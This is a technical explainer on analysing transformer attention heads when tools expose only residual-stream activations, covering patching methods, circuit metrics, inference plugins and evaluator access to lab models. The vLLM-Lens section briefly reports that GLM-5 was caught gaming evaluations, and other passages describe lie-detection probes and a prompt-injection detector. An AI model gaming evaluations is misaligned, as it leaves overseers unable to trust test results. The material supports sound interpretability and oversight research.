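# Analysing attention heads when only residual-stream activations are exposed

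## Attention heads, the residual stream and patching

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text through many similar layers in sequence. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Much of this research on transformers concerns attention heads, small units that copy information from one place in the text to another. In a typical study, researchers pick one narrow behaviour, find the heads that matter for it and identify what each one does, such as detecting a repeated name or copying a name to the output.

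Researchers usually establish those roles by reading and overwriting the outputs of individual heads. Some tools don't allow this because they expose only the residual stream, the running sum to which all the heads add their outputs.

### The residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, their paper on a browser tool for beginners, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. At each position in the sequence, the model looks up a vector for the token there, called its embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, followed by an MLP, which transforms each position's vector separately.

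The layers update the vector by addition. Write x_pre for the vector at a position before a block, x_mid for the vector between the attention layer and the MLP, and x_post for the vector after the block. At position *i*:

$$x_{\text{mid},i} = x_{\text{pre},i} + \text{Attn}_i(x_{\text{pre},1},\dots,x_{\text{pre},i})$$

$$x_{\text{post},i} = x_{\text{mid},i} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid},i})$$

The x_post of one block is the x_pre of the next. Each of these vectors is therefore the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing itself but through which all layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

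After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix *W<sub>U</sub>*. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply to a copy of the vector before each layer and again before the unembedding. It will matter in a few places.)

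### What a head computes

Each attention head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in the form used here, with vectors as rows. For head *h*, the query at position *i* is $q_i = x_i W_Q^h$, and the key and value at position *j* are $k_j = x_j W_K^h$ and $v_j = x_j W_V^h$, where *x* is x_pre. The head compares the query with the key at every position up to *i* and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

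$$a_{ij}^h = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the values, which the output matrix carries back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$\text{head}_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h \, v_j \, W_O^h$$

An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what gets copied and in what form. A head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

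The original description of the transformer does not look like a sum over heads. It lays the weighted values $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of all *H* heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues' argument that the two are the same takes one line. Cut the large matrix into *H* blocks, one for each head's stretch of the long vector, and the product becomes

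$$[\,r^1 \; r^2 \cdots r^H\,]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^h W_O^h$$

This identity is exact. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so each attention layer adds a sum of 12 vectors to the residual stream. Subtracting x_pre from x_mid gives that sum, but the individual heads' contributions can't be recovered from the sum alone.

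### Activation patching

Knowing what a head computes doesn't show whether the computation matters for a given answer, so researchers test this by intervening on the model's activations. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard method, activation patching, as three runs of the model. For example, the model should continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the first sentence and store the model's internal activations, then run the second and record the output. They then run the second sentence again, replacing the activation at one chosen place with the stored one from the first. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation at that place carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The sentence being run is called the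 original input, and the sentence that supplies the replacement is called the counterfactual input.

Patching can replace a head's output, an MLP's output or the whole residual stream at one layer and position. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, moving the entire layer-20 residual-stream state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", without access to any head.

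To measure the shift, most studies use the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In an invented example, the difference is +4 on the Eiffel Tower sentence and −4 on the Colosseum sentence, and a patch into the Colosseum run brings it to +2. The patch covers 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so its normalised score is 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most. Components that raise both logits equally do not affect it, and it is close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream, which probabilities are not. However, a patch that only removes the model's preference between the two cities would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5 without supplying any information about Paris.

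The counterfactual input also determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda show this by varying the Colosseum sentence. Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent its language. Any component that responds the same way to the original and counterfactual inputs will look irrelevant, however much the model depends on it.

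Patching works in two directions, one testing whether activations are sufficient for a behaviour and the other whether they are necessary. For example, the behaviour might be answering "Paris" to the Eiffel Tower sentence. Restoring, often called denoising in the literature, means running the Colosseum sentence and inserting Eiffel Tower activations. If the model then answers "Paris", those activations were sufficient. Corrupting, often called noising, means running the Eiffel Tower sentence and inserting Colosseum activations. If "Paris" disappears, the activations they replaced were necessary.

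Restoring and corrupting the same component can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either does nothing, because the other still works. Restoring can also overstate the importance of a late component, since its stored activation already reflects everything that the earlier layers computed correctly. This problem is especially serious for residual-stream states. A whole state from layer 20 contains the sum of everything that 20 layers have added at that position, so a successful restoration shows that the information was there by then, but gives much less evidence about which component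 put it there.

### Direct and total effects

When a patch changes one component, every later layer that receives the change responds to it. The component's total effect is the resulting change in output, including those responses, while its direct effect excludes them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the direct effect as the change in output when the component is set to its new value and every other component is held at its value from the unpatched run.

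Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct effect on the logits has a simple form. If a component's output at the final position changes from *a* to *ã*, the direct effect is

$$\frac{(\tilde a - a)\,G\,W_U}{\sigma}$$

where *σ* is the scale factor of the final normalisation, held fixed, and *G* is a learned rescaling. Only components at the final position can have a direct effect on the next-token prediction, since information crosses between positions only through attention heads. A head that acts at an earlier position may be indispensable and still have a direct effect of zero. The two measures can also part ways at the final position, because later layers may amplify a change or make up for it.

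### Path patching, pass by pass

Ordinary patching of a head gives its total effect and leaves open which later components passed the change on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to answer that question while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their counterfactual inputs use the same sentence frames with three unrelated names. The method needs a sender, which is one head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four forward passes:

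1. Run the counterfactual input and store the activations, including the sender's output.
2. Run the original input and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original input again. Freeze every head at its stored original output, except the sender, which gets its counterfactual output. Let the MLPs and normalisations recompute. Save the value that each receiver would now take.
4. Run the original input a last time, with the receivers set to the saved values and everything downstream of them recomputed as usual. Measure the logit difference.

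The third pass isolates the route by freezing all the other heads, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only along the residual stream and through MLPs. The fourth pass shows how much that route matters to the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. When the receiver is the final state, they call the result a direct effect, and they include routes through MLPs in it. McGrath and colleagues hold the MLPs fixed too, so the same head can get different numbers under the two definitions.

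Most of these steps access individual heads, though not all of them have to. The first pass reads one head's output, the second stores every head's output, and the third overwrites them all. But if every head in a layer keeps its original output, so does their sum, and someone who can read and write x_pre and x_mid could impose that sum directly by setting x_mid to the current x_pre plus the original run's stored value of x_mid minus x_pre. The sender's own layer is an exception, because the required change there is the sender's counterfactual output minus its original output, and the layer's total does not supply that vector. The fourth pass has to write inside a head when the receiver is a later head's query, key or value, but when the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, it only converts the saved state into logits.

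When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time without restricting the route, they missed several that Wang and colleagues had found, including some critical ones. They took this as a sign that path patching and extensive manual inspection were both needed. Path patching requires two further passes for each sender and each pair of sentences, and GPT-2 small alone has 144 possible senders. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses path patching over heads, but on the small model Gemma-2-2B, because causal patching is computationally intensive on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

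Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. They also note that if several identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them will pass the test. A good score therefore means that the chosen routes are sufficient, but there may be others.

### Circuits and how to test them

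A circuit is the part of a model's computation responsible for one behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it as a set of nodes, typically heads or MLPs, and edges that represent the flow of information between them. To run a circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences that lack the feature under study. They found that using zeros instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value.

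Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only circuit *C* is intact, and *F*(*M*) the figure for the whole model. Wang and colleagues set three tests:

- *C* is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *C* is complete if, for every subset *K* of *C*, |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small. The circuit and the model should still match after the same parts are knocked out of both.
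- *C* is minimal if, for every node *v* in *C*, there is some set *K* of other nodes in *C* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large. Every node should matter under some condition.

Their toy example shows why faithfulness is not enough. A model contains two identical chains of components, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with only one chain is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that chain from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty while the model still produces the answer. A circuit with both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because each node seems redundant while the other chain is intact but is needed once that chain is removed. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check in practice, so they tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and sets built greedily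 to maximise the mismatch between the circuit and the model.

Later work mostly reports faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller and colleagues use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component knocked out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with a simpler kind of completeness test, which knocks out the circuit and keeps the rest; a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) likewise reports the damage from removing a circuit as a separate measure of necessity.

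The ratio can exceed 1 because some heads work against the right answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a set of 189 heads that performs better alone than the intact model. Whether that counts as success depends on the aim, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores that summarise results across circuits of different sizes. One rewards high performance, and the other penalises any departure from the model's own behaviour, in either direction.

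These scores also depend heavily on how the knockout is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They differed in the replacement values, the token positions affected, and whether they replaced whole components or single connections. Seemingly minor changes of this kind substantially altered the measured faithfulness of published circuits. A percentage for a circuit therefore means little unless the reader knows the procedure, and a comparison between a circuit of heads and a circuit of whole layers must use the same procedure for both.

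For a circuit of heads, all of these tests involve replacing some heads in a layer while leaving the others unchanged. Access to the residual stream alone does not allow this. Which findings about heads can a researcher with only that access still reach? Can combined interventions on whole-layer states separate the role of a single head from those of the other heads in its layer?

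## Tools and access arrangements that expose only the residual stream

Almost any tool is fast enough for GPT-2 small. Speed matters much more for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and software that can run them quickly may give no access to individual heads.

### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, maintains vLLM-Lens, a plugin for vLLM. vLLM is an open-source inference engine, a program that runs trained models and produces text quickly for many requests at once. PyPI's *recent updates for vllm-lens* (2026) lists the plugin's first release on 13 March 2026 and version 1.1.0 a month later. Its developers wanted to study behaviour that may not show up in small models. For example, researchers had caught GLM-5, which has roughly 750 billion parameters, gaming evaluations but had not found this in smaller models.

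The plugin only lets users read the residual stream and add to it. It returns the residual-stream vector at every token for the layers a user names, and it can add a vector the user supplies at chosen layers. Researchers use the readings for probes, small classifiers that try to detect something such as lying from a model's internal state, and the additions for steering, which pushes the model towards a behaviour. Its documentation, on PyPI's *vLLM-lens* page, says that users who want other hooks must edit the source code, and recommends the older tools nnsight and TransformerLens to anyone who needs more flexibility.

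The developers timed each tool as it extracted one layer's residual stream while OPT-30B generated 1,000 completions. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than the standard Hugging Face Transformers library, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It ran about 20% slower than vLLM with no extraction. Much of the gain comes from vLLM itself, which the developers put at roughly ten times the speed of Transformers, so leaving out the other hooks probably explains little of it. The lead over nnsight may be temporary, because a development version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though it was 1.9 times slower on four.

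The developers also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing samples on five open models. This took just under two minutes on Gemma 3 27B with two GPUs, 5 minutes 43 seconds on GLM-5 with 20 GPUs, and 4 minutes 26 seconds on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 with 16 GPUs. Kimi K2.5 is about 14 times the size of Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model mentioned so far for whole-state patching.

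### Why the sum is easier to reach than the heads

A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one GPU. One common remedy, tensor parallelism, cuts each layer's weight matrices into pieces and gives every GPU one piece. In an attention layer the natural place to cut is between heads. If GPU *g* holds the set of heads $H_g$, and there are *G* GPUs, the attention layer's output is

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{h \in H_g} \text{head}_i^h\Big)$$

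Each GPU computes its own inner sum. An all-reduce operation then adds these partial sums and sends the total to every GPU. Each GPU adds that total to its own copy of x_pre, so they all end up with the same x_mid. The MLP works the same way, so every GPU holds an identical copy of the residual stream after each summation.

Each GPU holds an identical copy of the residual stream, so vLLM-Lens reads it from only one. When it adds a vector, it makes the same addition on every GPU so that the copies still match.

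Reading one head takes more bookkeeping. Suppose GPT-2 small ran on four GPUs, with three of a layer's 12 heads on each. To read the eighth head, a tool would have to locate it as the second of the three on the third GPU. It would also have to read the head before that GPU multiplies its heads' values by its share of the output matrix, because the same step sums over the three heads and the GPU sends only the sum to the all-reduce.

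The largest models need several machines, and the engine usually splits the model across them by layer. In the Kimi K2.5 test, each of four machines held a different range of layers, and each layer's heads were split across the four GPUs inside one machine.

Fast attention code can also make attention weights hard to capture. FlashAttention, a widely used example, computes the weights in small blocks and never stores the full table. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with DMI-Lib, a library that copies internal states out of a running model. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, DMI-Lib could capture x_pre, x_mid, the queries, keys and values, and each head's weighted sum of values, but it could not capture the attention weights without changes to the attention code. Capturing the residual stream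 left the model's output identical bit for bit, but capturing queries and keys in 16-bit arithmetic changed it slightly because the hook prevented the compiler from merging two steps.

Attention heads are therefore difficult, but not impossible, to access in a fast engine. DMI-Lib added only 0.4% to 6.8% to running time when processing text in batches, but it can only read activations, and head-level patching also requires changing them. The restriction in vLLM-Lens seems to reflect what its developers chose to build first, and they have said they will add features as they find uses for them.

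### Patching with a tool that only adds

vLLM-Lens has no command for replacing a state, which is what patching requires. Addition is enough, because a researcher can choose the vector that turns the present state into the desired one. If *x* is the state in the original run and *x̃* is the state from the counterfactual run that should replace it, then

$$x + (\tilde{x} - x) = \tilde{x}$$

Lincroft and colleagues moved the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum sentence. To do the same with vLLM-Lens, a researcher would run both sentences, save the layer-20 states, and subtract the state at the last token of "Colosseum" from the state at "Tower". The researcher would then run the Colosseum sentence again and add the difference at the last token of "Colosseum".

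This requires adding a vector at one position without changing the others. The plugin can do this, since the documented command takes a list of positions and the sample code passes a list with one entry. The scale should be 1, and norm_match should be off. The sample code turns norm_match on, and the documentation gives neither its definition nor its default. The name suggests that it rescales the added vector to the length of the state it is added to, which would make the patch produce the wrong state. For example, suppose the present state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the desired state is (3, 1). The difference is (0, −3). Rescaled to length 5, it becomes (0, −5), and adding it gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 1).

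A researcher can test the access arrangement by running two sentences of equal token length and, at one layer, replacing the first run's residual-stream activations at every position with the second run's. The later layers' output depends only on those activations, so the next-token logits should match the second run's, apart from rounding error.

Patching several positions in the same layer needs no extra runs, since all the differences can come from the same two saved runs. Patching several layers takes more runs because an edit at layer 5 changes the state at layer 10, so a difference calculated from the unedited run would no longer produce the intended state there. The researcher has to run the model with the first edit in place, read the new state at layer 10 and calculate the second difference from that. Each further layer requires another run.

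The plugin returns one vector per layer, but its documentation does not specify whether this is x_pre, x_mid or x_post. In all three cases, consecutive vectors differ by the sum of one attention output and one MLP output, which subtraction alone cannot separate. The version of path patching sketched earlier, which holds a layer's attention output fixed by writing to x_mid, needs both x_pre and x_mid. A user would have to add a hook to the plugin before trying it.

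### Tools that reach further

IBM's vLLM Hook, another plugin for the same engine, gives partial access to heads. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes three components, the first of which captures layer states and the second queries and keys. The plugin can use the queries and keys to recompute the attention weights of any head the user names, which gets around the problem with FlashAttention. A sample configuration lists 41 heads to watch in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B model. One application uses such heads to detect prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model is meant to override its instructions. The plugin flags a prompt when the chosen heads give little attention to the original instruction.

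Only the third component modifies the model's states, and it does so for whole layers. IBM's *vLLM.hook* page mentions "attention control" among the possible interventions, but none of the three components that Ko and colleagues describe overwrites a head's output. As shipped, the plugin would let a researcher see that a head attends to a repeated name, but not replace that head's output to test whether it matters.

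In August 2026, the interpretability research platform Neuronpedia released interp-engine, a more general tool built on vLLM. It can read and write activations at 34 standard hook points in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4 (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). Standard vLLM, according to Lin, supports only the residual stream. The engine ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers, so wider access need not sacrifice most of the speed. Lin mentions hook points in the attention layer but does not say whether a user can overwrite one head there without overwriting the others.

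| Tool | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Residual stream, one state per layer | Adds vectors to the residual stream |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Layer states, queries and keys | Layer states |
| DMI-Lib | x_pre, x_mid, queries, keys, values, head outputs before the output matrix, MLP states | Nothing |
| interp-engine | 34 hook points | The same 34 hook points |

Lin's engine also handles models with more than one residual stream, where each position carries several parallel vectors. The model mixes these vectors into a single input for each layer, then adds the layer's output back to each vector with a separate weight. A whole-state patch has to replace all the vectors, because patching only one would leave the original information in the others. Subtraction is also less informative if the vectors mix with one another between layers, because the difference between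 two states then contains that mixing as well as the layer's output.

### Closed models

Anyone with enough GPUs can add hooks to an open model, but the developer of a closed model decides what outsiders can access. When the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving text. METR's (2026) list of what OpenAI provided includes two versions of the model and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but no internal activations.

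Later arrangements went further. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Two Reuters reports describe the architecture exception differently. In the longer one, carried by CNA, model architecture is off limits. The shorter one, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions architecture only to report that Anthropic can have METR redact "certain" details of it from publications.

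The exception matters here because the number of heads in a layer is part of a model's architecture, and so is the number of residual streams. A hook on each head would reveal how many there are. Even raw residual-stream states would reveal the width of the vectors and, if the hook covered every layer, the number of layers. A strict reading could therefore rule out both kinds of access, while a looser one could allow METR to use Anthropic's own interpretability tools. The quoted terms do not specify which reading applies or list the permitted activations.

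On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" and other internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. Someone with both the code and a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, could put a hook anywhere in the model.

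The terms for individual assessors suggest narrower access. METR's access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints" from one large training run, according to OpenAI text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Sampling means generating text from a model, which requires no access to its internals. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints, UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Transluce gets selected models and the computing power to test them, mainly to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

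Goodfire is the assessor most likely to see activations. It is an interpretability company, and its researchers use its own platform to analyse model internals, according to OpenAI's statement. The Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that their access includes internal signals from training. These could be residual-stream states, the outputs of single heads or something else. Mother Jones complained that the phrase "deep access" in Goodfire's announcement had no clear meaning.

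The hook-level terms of all five arrangements remain unpublished, and critics have mostly raised other issues. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors could speak only to approved employees and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, METR said that outside researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. An evaluator with that much access could install the same hooks as the company's own researchers, including hooks on individual attention heads.

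## What residual states determine about the heads in a layer

Subtracting x_pre from x_mid gives the sum of a layer's head outputs. Whether a researcher can recover the individual heads from that sum depends mainly on which of the model's weights they have. If they have none, it depends on which states they can write into the model. The results below are original derivations from the attention equations unless a paper is named.

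### All weights known

vLLM-Lens runs open models, whose weights anyone can download. For these models, whole-state access hides nothing about the heads. Every head in a layer computes its queries, keys and values from x_pre, so a researcher who has saved x_pre at every position can repeat the computation outside the engine. This gives each head's output and also its attention weights, which fast attention code never stores.

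The heads receive a layer-normalised copy of x_pre, as in the block equations that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Weight Patching*. The researcher can compute the normalisation too, because it depends only on the incoming state and a few learned parameters. From here on, Attn and MLP include it. If the tool also returns x_mid, the researcher can easily check that the recomputed head outputs, plus the layer's output bias if it has one, add up to x_mid minus x_pre.

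Patching a head works by addition. Let *o* be the output of head *h* at position *i* in the original run and *õ* its output in the counterfactual run. Adding δ = *õ* − *o* to x_mid gives

$$x_{\text{mid},i} + \delta = x_{\text{pre},i} + \sum_{k \ne h} \text{head}_i^k + \tilde{o}$$

A hook on the head would produce exactly this state, because the other heads in the layer take no input from head *h* and their outputs are still correct. Everything later in the model depends on the layer only through x_mid, so the two interventions have identical effects. If a head acts at several positions, the researcher makes one addition at each. To knock a head out, the researcher adds −*o*, or the head's average output minus *o*.

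The same method can patch a head's query, keys or values separately. To patch only the query, a researcher computes the head's output from the counterfactual query and the original keys and values, then adds its difference from the original output to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore also run the last pass of Wang and colleagues' path patching, which overwrites the query, key or value input of a later head.

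Some tools can write x_post but not x_mid. By then the block's MLP has already run on the unpatched state, so adding δ is not enough. The correct addition is

$$\delta + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}} + \delta) - \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

For example, suppose the state is a single number, with x_mid = 1, δ = 2 and an MLP that returns max(0, *x* − 2). In the original run, the MLP adds 0 and x_post is 1. With the head patched, x_mid would be 3, the MLP would add 1 and x_post would be 4. The formula gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3, and adding this to the original x_post also gives 4. Adding δ alone would make x_post 3, but that is a different experiment, which measures the head's effect while the MLP in its own block stays at its original output.

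In many large models the MLP is a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks, only a few of which run on each token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each block, and a router uses the residual-stream state to pick four of them for each token. Patching a head can change which four the router picks, so the correction has to include the router.

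The remaining work is mostly engineering. The researcher has to load the relevant weights a second time, outside the engine, and match the engine's arithmetic closely enough to keep rounding errors small. Patching heads in several layers takes extra runs, as it does with whole states.

### Only the output matrix known

A researcher can sometimes separate the heads with much less. Let *r* be the heads' weighted values laid end to end, *H* heads of width *d<sub>h</sub>* each, and let *s* be x_mid minus x_pre, less any output bias. Then

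$$s = r\,W_O$$

where *W<sub>O</sub>* has *H* × *d<sub>h</sub>* rows and *d* columns, *d* being the width of the residual stream. This is a system of *d* linear equations in *H* × *d<sub>h</sub>* unknowns. It has exactly one solution if the rows of *W<sub>O</sub>* are linearly independent, which requires *H* × *d<sub>h</sub>* ≤ *d*. (Papers that write vectors as columns call this condition full column rank.) The solution is

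$$r = s\,W_O^{\top}\,(W_O W_O^{\top})^{-1}$$

Multiplying head *h*'s slice of *r* by its block of *W<sub>O</sub>* gives that head's output. The researcher can then patch the head at x_mid as before, without needing the query, key or value weights. The calculation does not give the attention weights, so it doesn't show which position the information came from.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists GPT-2 small as having 12 heads of width 64 and a residual stream of width 768. Since 12 × 64 = 768, each layer gives 768 equations in 768 unknowns, the most that many equations can determine. They determine each head's contribution uniquely unless the rows of the trained output matrix are linearly dependent, which anyone can check from the published weights.

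If a matrix's rows are independent but close to dependent, a small error in the reading can cause a large error in the recovered values. For example, two heads of width 1 in a stream of width 2 might have output rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). If their weighted values are 3 and −2, the sum is (1, −0.02), and solving the equations recovers 3 and −2. If a rounding error of 0.01 changes the sum to (1, −0.01), the solution becomes 2 and −1, so both values are off by 1.

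The head width is usually the stream width divided by the number of heads, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. This makes the matrix square. Several recent models don't follow this convention. The dimensions of the two DeepSeek models below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Stream width | Heads × head width | Can the output matrix alone separate the heads? |
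|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 × 64 = 768 | Yes, if it is invertible |
| gpt-oss (both sizes) | 2,880 | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 64 × 512 = 32,768 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 128 × 512 = 65,536 | No |

In gpt-oss, the residual stream gives 2,880 equations for the 4,096 unknowns in the heads' outputs, so at least 1,216 dimensions stay undetermined. This ambiguity affects every head, because the other 63 have 4,032 dimensions between them, enough to cover the whole stream unless their output matrices overlap in some unusual way. Whatever output is assumed for one head, the others can make up the difference.

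This count treats the heads as unrelated, which slightly overstates the problem. In gpt-oss, groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values. At the first token of a text, a head in a standard attention layer has only one position to attend to, so all eight heads in a group would produce the same vector. There would then be only 8 × 64 = 512 unknowns, and the sum would normally determine them. From the second token on, the attention weights are also unknown and the equations are no longer linear. It's unclear how much the shared values would help on a text of ordinary length.

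### No weights, ordinary patching

Without any weights, the researcher has only the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose that in one model, head A adds 3 to the logit difference at the final position and head B subtracts 2, while in a second model, head A adds 1 and head B has no effect. Suppose also that each head's counterfactual output contributes 0. The table shows what the layer contributes after each patch.

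| Heads patched | Heads at +3 and −2 | Heads at +1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1 | +1 |
| A only | −2 | 0 |
| B only | +3 | +1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Whole-state patching can produce only the first and last rows, where the two models agree. Adding patches at other layers or positions does not help distinguish them, because everything after this layer depends on the two heads only through the sum of their outputs. Studying the heads individually would show two strong, opposed components in the first model and one weak component in the second.

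GPT-2 small has some opposed heads. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, also found them in Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They gave the model false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. They used each head's block of the output matrix to measure how far the head pushed the model towards London or Warsaw, the memorised answer. Head 7 in layer 15 promoted the memorised city, while head 14 in layer 19 promoted the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the layer 15 head's value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time.

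These two heads are in different layers, so a researcher could distinguish them using whole-layer states, but could not separate the memory head from the 15 others in layer 15. A researcher with the weights could reproduce the intervention through the residual stream by adding −1.7 times the head's output *o*, because −0.7*o* − *o* = −1.7*o*. Pythia's attention layer and MLP run in parallel on x_pre, so the researcher can add this at x_post without the MLP correction.

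Changing the counterfactual sentence can reveal more about the heads. If one sentence switches off head A and leaves head B unchanged, the layer's contribution in the first model drops from +1 to −2, which shows that the layer contains something negative. But we still could not tell from the sum whether one head or five produced the −2.

Patching whole states can show a researcher only which outputs an attention layer returns for which inputs. In ordinary patching, those inputs come from a limited set of real sentences, so a researcher who could write any state would learn much more.

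### No weights, freely chosen states

The heads at +3 and −2 show why. Suppose the layer receives two positions, and the earlier one has a value of 1 while the current one has a value of 0. The researcher writes states for which the earlier position's score exceeds the current one's by 2*t* in head A and by *t* in head B, and varies *t*. With σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), the two heads together contribute

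$$3\,\sigma(2t) - 2\,\sigma(t)$$

The two heads together contribute 0.5 at *t* = 0, and their contribution approaches 1 at large *t*. A single head that contributes at most 1 would give the same results in both cases. At *t* = 1, however, the two heads contribute 1.18. This rules out the single head, whose contribution cannot exceed 1 because its attention weight cannot.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved a general version. A head's behaviour depends on its weights only through two products, one for where it attends and one for what it copies:

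$$A^h = \frac{W_Q^h (W_K^h)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad B^h = W_V^h W_O^h$$

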